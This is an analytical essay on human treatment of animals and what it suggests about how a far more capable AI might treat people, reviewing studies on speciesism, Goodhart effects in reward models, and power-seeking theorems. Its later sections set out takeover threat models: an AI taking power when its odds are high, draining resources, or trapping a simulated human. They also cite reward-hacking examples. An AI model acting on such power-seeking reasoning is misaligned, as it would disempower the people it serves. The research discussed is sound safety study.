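In one study, 250 people read about humans with mental impairments and chimpanzees with the same mental abilities and capacity to suffer. They chose which of two patients should get a life-saving medicine. In another study's scenario, scientists had enhanced some of the chimpanzees to human levels or beyond. Most participants favoured the human when abilities were equal, and about half still did when the chimpanzee was more capable.

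In *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2020) asked 207 children aged five to nine and 222 adults which of two sinking boats they would save. When one boat held one human and the other held one dog, the children split almost evenly.

| Study | Who chose | Choice | Human | Equal or undecided | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caviola and colleagues | Adults | Human or equally capable chimpanzee (both at the higher level) | 78% | 19% | 3% |
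| Caviola and colleagues | Adults | Human or more capable chimpanzee (some enhanced) | 53% | 18% | 29% |
| Wilks and colleagues | Adults | One human or one dog | 85% | 7% | 8% |
| Wilks and colleagues | Children | One human or one dog | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| Wilks and colleagues | Adults | One human or one pig | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Wilks and colleagues | Children | One human or one pig | 57% | 25% | 18% |

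When the choice was between one human and a hundred dogs, 71 percent of the children saved the dogs and 61 percent of the adults saved the human. (Wilks and colleagues write in the abstract that "almost all adults" did, which seems too strong for dogs.) In a smaller follow-up, they asked what a man who always does the right thing would do and got similar results, so the children weren't just choosing the animals they liked.

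People give some weight to intelligence when judging whom to save. In the chimpanzee studies, support for saving the human fell as the chimpanzee's abilities rose. But when one human was more capable than another, 67 percent of people in the first study said it was equally right to save either, compared with 51 percent when both patients were chimpanzees. People seem more willing to rank members of other species by ability than members of their own.

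People don't seem to judge an animal by what is normal for its species. Caviola and colleagues described aliens from species that were typically as intelligent as humans and from species that typically were not, and the difference had no significant effect on how people treated individual aliens. People do, however, apparently treat a creature worse for being an animal. Participants favoured both kinds of alien over monkeys. In a later study, 57 percent would harm a monkey to help a human but only 35 percent would harm an alien, even though participants rated the typical alien's mind about the same as the typical monkey's.

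Some of this preference for humans comes from a more general belief that everyone should look after their own kind. In another study, a rescuer could bring food either to trapped humans or to trapped chimpanzees of similar ability. 79 percent of participants said a human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60 percent said a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees. Many people therefore don't think that humans matter more from every point of view, though the gap between 79 and 60 percent suggests that some do.

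The studies don't support the idea that adults' greater intelligence narrows their concern for animals. Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can suffer, and the children's answers didn't change significantly between ages five and nine. Wilks and colleagues suspect that people learn the adult view later, perhaps as they discover how society uses animals. Children who were regularly around dogs prioritized humans over dogs less strongly, which also points to experience, though families that keep dogs may differ in other ways.

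Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, found the same gap between children and adults in the United States and Spain, using a story in which magical snow had made some people and monkeys much cleverer than others. In one question, participants chose between saving a really smart person and a "super smart" monkey that was cleverer than any human. On a scale from −1 (everyone saves the person) to +1 (everyone saves the monkey), adults were nearly evenly split, averaging −0.20 in the United States and −0.09 in Spain, while children leaned towards the monkey, averaging +0.41 and +0.45.

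These are answers to strange hypothetical questions, but the attitudes do seem to predict behaviour. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *The moral standing of animals*, found that a measure of bias in favour of one's own species predicted what people ate and how much money and time they gave to help animals.

### Pets, livestock and wild animals

Pigs are similar to dogs in size and intelligence, yet many people who would spend thousands on surgery for a dog eat pigs. *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) distinguishes the tendency to put humans above animals from the tendency to put some animals above others. Research reviewed in *Humans first* (Caviola and colleagues) suggests that people deal with the conflict between caring about animals and eating them partly by playing down the minds of the animals they eat. They are more inclined to deny that an animal can suffer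 if they see it as food than if they see it as a pet.

People don't seem indifferent to animals. Faunalytics' *How People Value The Lives Of Animals Relative To Humans*, a summary of research on when people think it acceptable to sacrifice an animal, notes that participants allowed more harm to animals than to humans but still had reservations about harming animals. Most people give animals some weight, but not enough to stop eating pigs.

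People also care for the same animals they use. Pastoral peoples have lived closely with their herds, and eaten them, for millennia. A farmer may sit up all night with a cow in a difficult labour and send the calf to slaughter in the spring. The farmer's concern can be sincere even though the calf is useful, but the farmer's livelihood limits how far it goes. Researchers have proposed a Shepherd Test for AI systems, modelled on this mixture of care, manipulation and use.

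People have changed domesticated animals by choosing which ones breed. Dogs descend from wolves and now read human gestures and crave human company. Modern meat chickens grow so fast that many have trouble walking. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at a time, so a weaker species can flourish in numbers while most of its members live badly. Even loving pet owners routinely decide whether their animals mate, whom they live with and when they die. People have also kept more or fewer animals as their need for them changed, as with working horses.

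Conservation may be a partial exception, since people protect wolves and whales that they neither own nor eat. It comes closer to respect when it means leaving a habitat alone. But conservationists often care about species or ecosystems more than individual animals. In the Galápagos Islands, they shot tens of thousands of introduced goats because the goats were destroying the vegetation that giant tortoises need. This was probably good for the tortoises, but the conservationists' concern for nature did not protect the goats.

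### Does power make people worse at seeing another's point of view?

Perhaps the strong mistreat the weak because power itself makes them inattentive. In an experiment published in 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to recall either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them, and then to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw the E so that it read correctly from their own perspective and backwards to anyone facing them. From this and related experiments, the researchers concluded that power weakens perspective-taking.

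The finding has not replicated well. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in its catalogue of psychology replications, lists one attempt, from the large project Many Labs 3, and records it as a failure. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried the task in person and with online participants in the United States and Britain. Only the American online group leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33). A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the result is compatible with no effect or a moderate effect in either direction.

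In related research on power, a conference abstract by Luo and Schnall (2023), *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, reports five studies in which powerful participants had less empathy for others' pain, though the effect depended on personality. Helping is more direct evidence of how people treat others. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined studies of whether a temporary sense of power makes people less helpful. In one of its models, covering 105 results, the average effect was −0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.10. The results varied a lot between studies, so power may make some people less helpful and others more so.

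These experiments tested only mild or temporary power. Remembering a time when one was in charge is very different from owning someone or being able to ignore them for life, so the experiments can't rule out that lasting power corrupts. They do suggest that people shouldn't treat it as established that power makes people worse at understanding others. Farmers, for instance, have power over their animals and often understand them very well.

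### How much of this carries over to AI

The games are a poor guide to a superintelligence because the gaps in intelligence between players are so small. In the Heidelberg experiment, the two groups had overlapping IQ ranges, 76 to 106 and 102 to 127, and everyone could follow the rules, remember a betrayal and retaliate. The LessWrong post *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation* argues that Jones's sample has no implications for AI systems that lack human motives, because it contains only humans. That is slightly too strong, because the arithmetic that makes cooperation pay in a repeated game applies to any player that wants points and expects to meet the same partner again, as long as that partner has leverage.

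The intelligence gap between people and animals is about the right kind for a comparison with AI and people, but how people treat animals also depends on human psychology. People evolved to live in groups, raise helpless children and keep track of favours, and some of their concern for animals is probably a by-product. For example, people are kinder to puppies partly because puppies look a bit like babies. An AI that people built from scratch needn't respond that way. One that learned from human writing might pick up human attitudes to other species, and its treatment of people would depend heavily on which attitudes it picked up. People would be safer if it learned that humans come first. If it learned instead that everyone should look after their own kind, it might favour other AI systems, and most of the people who wanted the chimpanzee to feed the chimpanzees would have little basis for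 objecting.

Still, the human record shows that a large gap in capability doesn't always lead to indifference, and that intelligence and knowledge don't reliably produce much care. Humans are far more capable than dogs and don't generally treat them as raw material. They also understand fairly well that pigs suffer, yet they farm them by the hundreds of millions.

A more hopeful reading is that human treatment of animals is improving, and that a more advanced civilisation would treat them better still. Wilks and colleagues found that older adults favoured humans over dogs more strongly than younger adults did, and think this may reflect the animal rights movement that emerged in the 1970s. But human brains have not changed noticeably since then. It seems more likely that people heard new arguments and became rich enough to act on them, since refusing meat is easier with a full supermarket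 nearby. A very capable AI might also have plenty of resources, but it would need to be open to the arguments too. And concern for animals has not reduced the overall use of animals. World meat production is now about five times what it was in the early 1960s, because more people can afford meat.

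## Can a far more capable agent pursue what a weaker agent wants?

A far more capable agent that is willing to do what a weaker one wants still has to find out what that is. Adults of similar ability can mostly do this by asking each other. But the more capable agent can do things that the weaker one has never imagined, and the weaker one may have no opinion about them, or none that anyone could discover by asking.

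### Humans who serve ants

People can't give examples of options that no human could think of, so the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2025), in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, instead imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests. The humans serve because the ants have shaped what they want, not because the ants have anything to trade. "Aligned" means that the humans do what ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what a kindly entomologist would do for them. The chapter makes most of its argument through short memoirs by such humans, who live under different arrangements.

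In the opening memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They are better at these jobs than ants and do nothing else, like an AI that its designers have confined to familiar tasks. When ants start dying of a disease, the humans carry on with their work. They have never studied disease and aren't sure the deaths call for a response.

The next humans may act as they like, and they find killing anteaters deeply satisfying. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the anteaters beside the ant colonies so that they can spear them immediately. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans. These humans represent an AI with a badly chosen reward. Conitzer argues that nobody could explain an anteater farm to an ant even afterwards, whereas in most stories of this kind people could have foreseen the disaster.

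A more cautious arrangement lets the humans study freely but keeps their work for the ants much as it was, as might happen if engineers trained an AI only on demonstrations. These humans identify the fungus that is killing the colonies but do nothing new about it, and with fewer bridges to build, they have more time for study. Other humans are allowed only to give advice, like an AI that answers questions and never acts. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection. A looser rule allows any action that ants would recognise. The humans can then steer infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

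Two further arrangements give the humans much more freedom. In one, the humans may not change certain "sacred concepts", such as the Ant Hill, but may do anything else to protect the ants. This is like giving an AI a list of things it must never alter. The humans fill other planets with laboratories and plan to move the Earth to safety as the sun ages. The ants stay on Earth for ever, even if they would have accepted slightly different hills to live on other planets.

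In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council resembles an AI that is uncertain about human preferences and learns about them from behaviour. After some controversy, it decides to send ants away at close to the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. If the council settled for maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would mostly be following its own view of what is good for ants.

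### Not knowing the means and not knowing the end

Insofar as ants want anything, they want to live, and an antifungal would save the colonies that die of the fungus. Their goal is clear, but a rule about which means the helper may use prevents the treatment. The rule is sensible, because ants can't tell an antifungal from something that would harm them, such as an anteater farm. A weaker agent in this position can forbid every action it can't judge and lose most of the help, or it can permit those actions and trust the helper.

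People are easier to help than ants because they can state their goals in general terms. Someone with plague in 1348 knew nothing about bacteria but wanted to recover, and an antibiotic would have cured them. A helper that shares a person's goal can pursue it by means that nobody else understands.

The gap in concepts is more serious when it affects the goal itself. Some goals rest on a mistaken picture of the world. Conitzer mentions that people may care what happens to ghosts, and it is unclear how an AI that knows there are no ghosts should act on that concern. A comment under Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) quotes a puzzle about a robot that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and wants none of them to be blue. The world isn't a flat grid, so it is hard to say what the robot wants. Other goals don't cover new cases. Nearly everyone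 wants to survive, but few people have a settled view on whether a perfect copy of their mind, running on a computer, would count as survival.

Conitzer concludes that many current ideas for aligning AI don't seem adequate for a system as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. They may still work for weaker systems, such as AIs that are only somewhat cleverer than people, or that far surpass them at engineering but not at everything. Conitzer suspects that many researchers really have these weaker systems in mind. Aligning a true superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy. Conitzer doesn't think this makes it hopeless, since computer scientists often find workable methods for problems they can't solve efficiently in general.

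The analogy has limits, some of which Conitzer points out. Humans and ants both evolved, whereas people are building AI systems and often train them on human writing. Readers also feel sorry for the humans who give up science to build bridges, which may distort their view of whether the arrangement is good for the ants.

The most important difference between people and ants is probably that people can learn a great deal of what a cleverer agent knows. Conitzer accepts that people have much left to learn but sees no reason to be confident that they can eventually understand everything important. The chapter's example is quantum physics, which people still don't understand intuitively after a century. This example isn't very worrying, because physicists use the theory extremely well and anyone can say whether they like what a device based on it does for them.

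### Agreement on ordinary options

Two agents can also disagree about options that both understand. They may agree closely about most options but disagree about which one is best when there are very many.

*Why the tails come apart* (2015) explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread around their average) above average in intelligence, and about 500 are three above. The ten are richer on average, but because there are so few of them, probably none is also exceptionally conscientious. A few of the 500 probably are, so the richest person is unlikely to be one of the ten.

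The same thing happens when a stronger agent chooses on a weaker agent's behalf. Suppose each agent's ratings of the options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.9. When the stronger agent rates an option at x, the weaker agent rates it at 0.9x on average. Let E be the expected highest rating among n options. The weaker agent would get E on average if it could search all n options itself, but it gets 0.9E from the stronger agent's favourite, a shortfall of 0.1E.

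E grows slowly with the number of options, n. It is about 1.54 for ten options. For larger numbers, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 4.87 for a million options. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 6.45 for ten billion.

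| Number of options | Best available to the weaker agent | What it gets from the stronger agent's favourite | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 4.87 | 4.38 | 0.49 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 5.80 | 0.64 |

The shortfall grows, but the weaker agent still gains a lot from having more options. A random option would be worth 0 to it on average, and it gets nine-tenths of the best available value however many options there are. If it could search only ten options by itself, it would get 1.54, so it would do much better letting the stronger agent choose from a million.

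This assumes that the extra options are more of the same kind. A stronger agent would also find new kinds of options, and a correlation among familiar options is poor evidence about new ones. Alexander makes a similar point about happiness. Scandinavian countries rank first when researchers ask people to rate their lives, but Latin American countries do when the question is about positive emotions. Two people with slightly different ideas of happiness will agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and might not notice that their ideas differ until someone asks them to compare Costa Rica with Finland.

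People with different moral views also mostly agree about ordinary cases, such as giving to charity. But a utilitarian might think a universe full of euphoric nervous tissue is best, while a religious person, as Alexander observes, would consider it an abomination rather than second best. Two agents' ratings of options like these could be negatively correlated.

### When a wider choice stops helping

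How much the weaker agent gains also depends on the kind of mistakes the stronger agent makes. We can treat the stronger agent's rating of an option as the option's true value to the weaker agent plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, huge ones are much more common than under a bell curve. An extremely high rating may then be more likely to come from a huge error than from an extremely good option.

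In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study an agent that picks at random among the options rated above some threshold. They prove that if the rating errors are unrelated to the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of the agent's picks returns to that of a random option as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, the average instead grows without limit.

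Choosing the option that scores best on a measure can turn out badly for a user even when the measure correlates strongly with what the user wants. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. They scored 100,000 versions of the program on the user's actual satisfaction and on a measure that underestimated the drift. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that did best on the measure scored only 986 for actual satisfaction, when the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems. They also give a rough rule for some measures with very heavy-tailed errors. It implies that, at a correlation of 0.9, narrowing the choice to fewer than the top 49 percent of options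 on the measure can be harmful.

Researchers can check how often this happens with language models. In a common technique, a model writes many answers and a second program, called a reward model, picks the one it scores highest. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers 65 combinations of reward models and tasks. In six of them, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer. Limiting the number of answers the reward model could choose from raised accuracy in those six by about nine percentage points.

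Even without heavy tails, a reward model can pick a wrong answer when it chooses among many. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) found that correct answers scored higher on average but that wrong answers' scores often varied more. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, correct answers average one point higher, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. By their formula, the highest score among wrong answers matches the highest among correct ones at about exp(1² ÷ (2 × 0.3²)), or roughly 260 answers. With many more answers than that, the reward model will usually pick a wrong one.

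The key condition here is that the errors depend on how good the option is. Gui and colleagues prove that even normally distributed errors can make the choice worse than random if the errors vary most for bad options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) presents a case where maximising the measure minimises the true goal. A stronger agent's errors could well follow this pattern. It has the least evidence about what a weaker agent wants when the options are unlike anything the weaker agent has experienced, and some of those options would be terrible.

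### Would the weaker agent still have a say?

One reply is that the stronger agent should follow the weaker agent's idealised preferences, meaning what the weaker agent would want if it knew more and reasoned better. Conitzer's council attempts this. Some philosophers define a person's good in a similar way. Peter Railton defines it as roughly what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want.

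Small corrections like this still give the person a say. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, someone who wants a gin and tonic is about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin. A friend who takes the glass away is doing what the person wants, and the person would agree as soon as the friend explained. Nobody can check the council's conclusions with the ants in this way, and another council might reach different conclusions with equal confidence. Idealised preferences therefore seem most trustworthy when talking to the person would have worked just as well. If the council looked for objective moral truths instead, it would no longer be asking what ants want.

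A modest stronger agent would admit that it doesn't know what the weaker one wants, and would ask before doing anything drastic. Suppose an AI thinks a new treatment has a 60 percent chance of benefiting a patient by 10 units and a 40 percent chance of harming the patient by 10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the patient can tell whether the treatment is good, asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the patient will refuse a bad one. But if the patient judges correctly only with probability q, asking is worth 6q − 4(1 − q) = 10q − 4, which is worse than going ahead when q is below 0.6.

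An AI that consults people only to find out what is good for them has less reason to ask as the gap in capability widens. It treats a refusal only as evidence of what is good for them, as the parent of Darwall's toddler does, and paternalism towards children often takes this form. An AI that respected people would accept a refusal even if it expected them to be wrong. People would then keep the final decision, but they would miss some good treatments.

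Another comment under Alexander's essay proposes a way for the stronger agent to be cautious without consulting the weaker one. The stronger agent scores each option under several ways of valuing outcomes that roughly agree about ordinary cases, then chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. This would probably rule out the universe of euphoric tissue, because it is abominable under some moral views. The method protects the weaker agent from disasters but gives it little say, since the stronger agent decides which valuations to include.

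The stronger agent could also give the weaker one more options instead of choosing outcomes for it. The humans might clear paths to new sources of food and let the ants decide whether to take them. This leaves more decisions to the ants than the council does, but only about options they can understand. An ant could wander into a spaceship without choosing to visit another planet. The stronger agent also decides what to offer, so if it can predict the weaker agent's choices, it can select options that lead to the outcome it prefers. Some benefits can't be optional for each individual. An antifungal, for example, affects the whole colony. An agent that provides options can usually take them back too, so republican theorists would still call the relationship domination.

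People have an advantage over ants here because their judgement can improve. One of Alexander's commenters describes morality as something people have extended slowly at its edges, adding new parts and revising old ones to fit. A stronger agent could introduce new options about as fast as people learn to judge them. But if an AI already had a cure that people couldn't yet assess, it would have to decide whether to wait while patients died.

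## Do unrelated goals turn into conflict when one agent is much stronger?

A much stronger agent may come into conflict with a weaker one even if it has no wish to help or harm it. The main reason to think so is instrumental convergence, which means that agents with unrelated goals may still want the same resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) recalls an example of Minsky's, in which a machine with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. It does this because it can use their atoms, without any hostility toward people.

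Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in 2012. He wrote that some means would help with a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

### Why power helps with most goals

Turner and colleagues expressed the idea mathematically. In their model, an agent moves between states, and its goal is a reward function that gives each state a number. Suppose the agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and in four of them the best outcome is in the room. With n states in the room, the share of assignments that put the best outcome there is n/(n + 1), which rises as n grows.

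The paper proves a more general result. Roughly, if the options left after one irreversible choice include a copy of the options left after another, then at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among the states favour the first choice as favour the second. The paper only conjectures that far-sighted agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Turner and colleagues also define a measure called POWER, which is the average value that a state offers an agent over many possible goals:

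POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the starting state s, and V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from there on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, so an agent with γ near 1 is far-sighted. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent happens to start, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an inescapable dead end has a POWER of 1/2. A state in the two-state room has a POWER of 2/3, which is the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

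One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

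### What a capability gap adds

Tarsney proves that an agent whose goals we know nothing about is more likely than not to choose a situation that offers everything the alternative does and more. Few real choices are like this, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two buttons. The first button lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with anything except one outcome is certain to be satisfied with the first button, but has an 11/12 chance with the second. An agent that wants exactly one outcome has a 1/9 chance of getting it with the first button and a 1/4 chance with the second. So we can't say which button a power-seeking agent would press without knowing something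 about what it wants.

This difficulty mostly disappears if an agent could gain something close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of the kind Tarsney studies would be better off without such power. People today rarely get the chance to gain it, and pursuing great power is risky for them and rules out a quiet private life. A superintelligence might have a much better chance of gaining it.

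Suppose an agent values its current prospects at 0.6, absolute power at 1 and a failed attempt to gain it at 0. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 60 percent. With a 5 percent chance, the agent would leave everyone alone, but with a 90 percent chance it would try to take power, even though its goals were the same. If its current prospects were worth 0.95, it would refrain even with a 90 percent chance. Tarsney notes that power is less tempting to agents who already expect to do very well or would lose a lot by seeking it.

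A model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares shows how indifference alone can cause harm. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes the model as a universe divided into regions, with a superintelligent agent that moves resources between them. The agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and it strictly prefers to drain it if the resources would achieve more elsewhere. A weaker agent living in such a region has only its own leverage to protect it.

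A gap in intelligence also removes some exceptions to instrumental convergence. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an agent may not adopt the usual instrumental goals when other agents respond to what it wants. For example, their responses may give it a reason to become trustworthy. A weaker agent that can't read the stronger one's goals can't influence it in this way.

### A simulated human and a simulated AI

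The series *Experiments in instrumental convergence* examines whether AIs that learn faster than people will compete with them by default. Its experiments, which Harris and Suo (2022) continue in *Instrumental convergence*, simulate two simple agents on a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI.

Each agent gets a random goal, which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every joint state (a pair of positions the two agents can occupy). The human learns the best way to pursue its goal while the AI moves at random. The experimenters then freeze the human's behaviour, and the AI learns the best way to pursue its own goal in response to that fixed behaviour. They repeat this for many pairs of goals and average how well each agent does from each joint state, which gives a version of POWER for each agent. Freezing the human represents the capability gap, since people might seem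 to stand still to an AI that learns far faster than they do.

The first grid is three by three. The agents can share a square, so they can't block each other and there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. When their goals are identical, their POWER is identical in every state. Both do best with the AI in the centre, where it has the most moves. Even the human's POWER is slightly higher with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner (0.9206) than the other way round (0.9139). This makes sense because the AI is better at getting what they both want.

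When the goals are unrelated, the human's POWER is highest when the human is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. The AI's POWER is also highest when the AI is in the centre, and it barely depends on where the human is. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5, so positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

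The agents can walk through each other, but they still get in each other's way because the value each agent places on a position depends on where the other agent is. Whenever the AI moves, the squares around the human change in value.

We can work out a one-move version by hand. The human picks one of two rows, and then the AI picks a column. Each square has one random value between 0 and 1 for the human and another for the AI. The human expects the AI to choose at random, so they pick the row with the higher average of their own values. The AI knows which row the human picked and chooses the square in it that the AI values most.

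| Goals | Columns the AI can choose from | Human's average result | AI's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Identical | 2 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Unrelated | 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Unrelated | 2 | 0.617 | 0.667 |

Giving the AI a second column to choose from helps the human if they share a goal and hurts the human if they don't. But when their goals are unrelated, the human gets 0.617 whether the AI pursues its own goal or picks its column at random. If the human could see the AI's column before picking a row, it would get 0.667 whatever the AI did. So in this version, the human loses out because it can't respond to a change in its surroundings, and the AI's skill at pursuing its own goal makes no difference. The grid experiments are more complicated because the agents keep moving, but the same effect could occur there.

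Harris and Suo also measured how much the goals must have in common before the conflict disappears. They gave the agents identical goals with some probability and unrelated goals otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2. This threshold depends heavily on how the goals are mixed. Here the AI has a one-in-five chance of sharing the human's goal completely, which is quite different from reliably sharing a fifth of what the human cares about. In the one-move version, the same mixing makes the AI's second column harmless to the human at 0.3, since 0.3 × 0.783 + 0.7 × 0.617 is about 0.667. We can't infer from either number how closely a real AI's goals would have to match ours.

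### What changes when the agents can block each other

In the follow-up, Harris and Suo put two agents with unrelated goals in a maze of 31 squares, which gives 961 joint states. They compared short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1), for which a reward ten steps away is worth almost nothing, with far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99), for which it keeps about 90 percent of its value. They then barred the agents from sharing a square, which left 930 joint states and let one agent block the other.

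| Agents | Correlation of POWER when they can share a square | Correlation when they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents' interests were less opposed when the agents could block each other's movement. Each had fewer moves when the other stood next to it, so they shared a small interest in keeping apart.

One corner of the maze is a dead-end corridor, and the far-sighted AI's POWER is highest when the human is inside and the AI is close enough to shut it in. The human's POWER is much lower there than elsewhere. Discussing the result, Harris points out that the AI would have to stand at the mouth of the corridor to block it, which would limit the AI's own moves. The AI therefore benefits from being able to trap the human, even though it would often rather not do so. Republican theorists would call this domination. Signs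 of the blocking option appeared fairly suddenly as γ rose above 0.9, which surprised the experimenters.

These correlations measure how consistently the agents' interests are opposed, but not how much either agent could lose. In one comparison, with short-sighted agents who could share a square, moving the AI from a corridor to a junction lowered the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.653, or about 4 percent. The trapped human is a more serious case, but it can still move and collect rewards inside the corridor. The AI has no way to kill the human or use up the floor in these worlds.

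### How far the experiments reach

The simulated human always behaves as though the AI moved at random, even when the AI is standing in front of it. Real people would notice, and might change their plans or try to switch the AI off. The measure of human power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) is more realistic here because it accounts for what people know about the AI's actions and what they expect others to do. The AI's task in that paper is also to increase human power, so it has no separate goal that could conflict with that task.

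The experiments also include only one size of capability gap. Testing whether a larger gap makes conflict worse would require varying how quickly the human can relearn, from as fast as the AI to not at all. The experiments show that unrelated goals can bring a frozen human and an optimising AI into conflict, but not that the gap causes it. The one-move version gives some reason to expect that a human who could respond quickly would lose much less.

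The result for identical goals may be too hopeful, because the AI in it learns exactly how the human behaves, so neither has to worry about what the other will do. Two surgeons who both want a patient to live may still fight over who operates if each thinks the other is incompetent.

Harris acknowledges other limits, describing the findings as existence proofs based on "anecdotal examples" rather than a systematic study. The results also seem to depend fairly strongly on the behaviour the experimenters give the AI while the human is learning. POWER can also differ from what people usually mean by power. A commenter objects that babies would have more POWER than adults, because every choice in a finite life closes off others, and Harris accepts the reasoning. The same commenter notes that a superhuman paperclip maximiser might be useless for any other purpose and still be very powerful in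 the ordinary sense.

### Thorstad's objection

Even if power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents would seize it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for AI catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, which the paper calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue things like power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other things matter too, such as fairness and the welfare of others.

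Defenders of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit often argue that training will give AI systems the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees that this happens. One simulated agent, which lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. But these were simple systems, and Thorstad doubts that such errors would grow into indifference to humanity's fate in a system that understands people well. When the language model GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is fairly weak evidence, because an AI that didn't care about people could also understand why the plan is objectionable, and what a model says in a conversation may differ from what it does with real power.

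Thorstad is more persuasive about the mathematics. Turner and colleagues' theorem counts the ways of shuffling an agent's rewards, but training doesn't shuffle rewards. Someone who would help an old woman across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of rearranging that person's values would favour a crime, but this doesn't make the person likely to commit one.

Counting states also gives strange results if we model the world differently. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent might count sheep and which it can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most goals now favour going to Dreamland. If real agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because Dreamland's states are all much alike, then the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to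 whether an agent will choose it.

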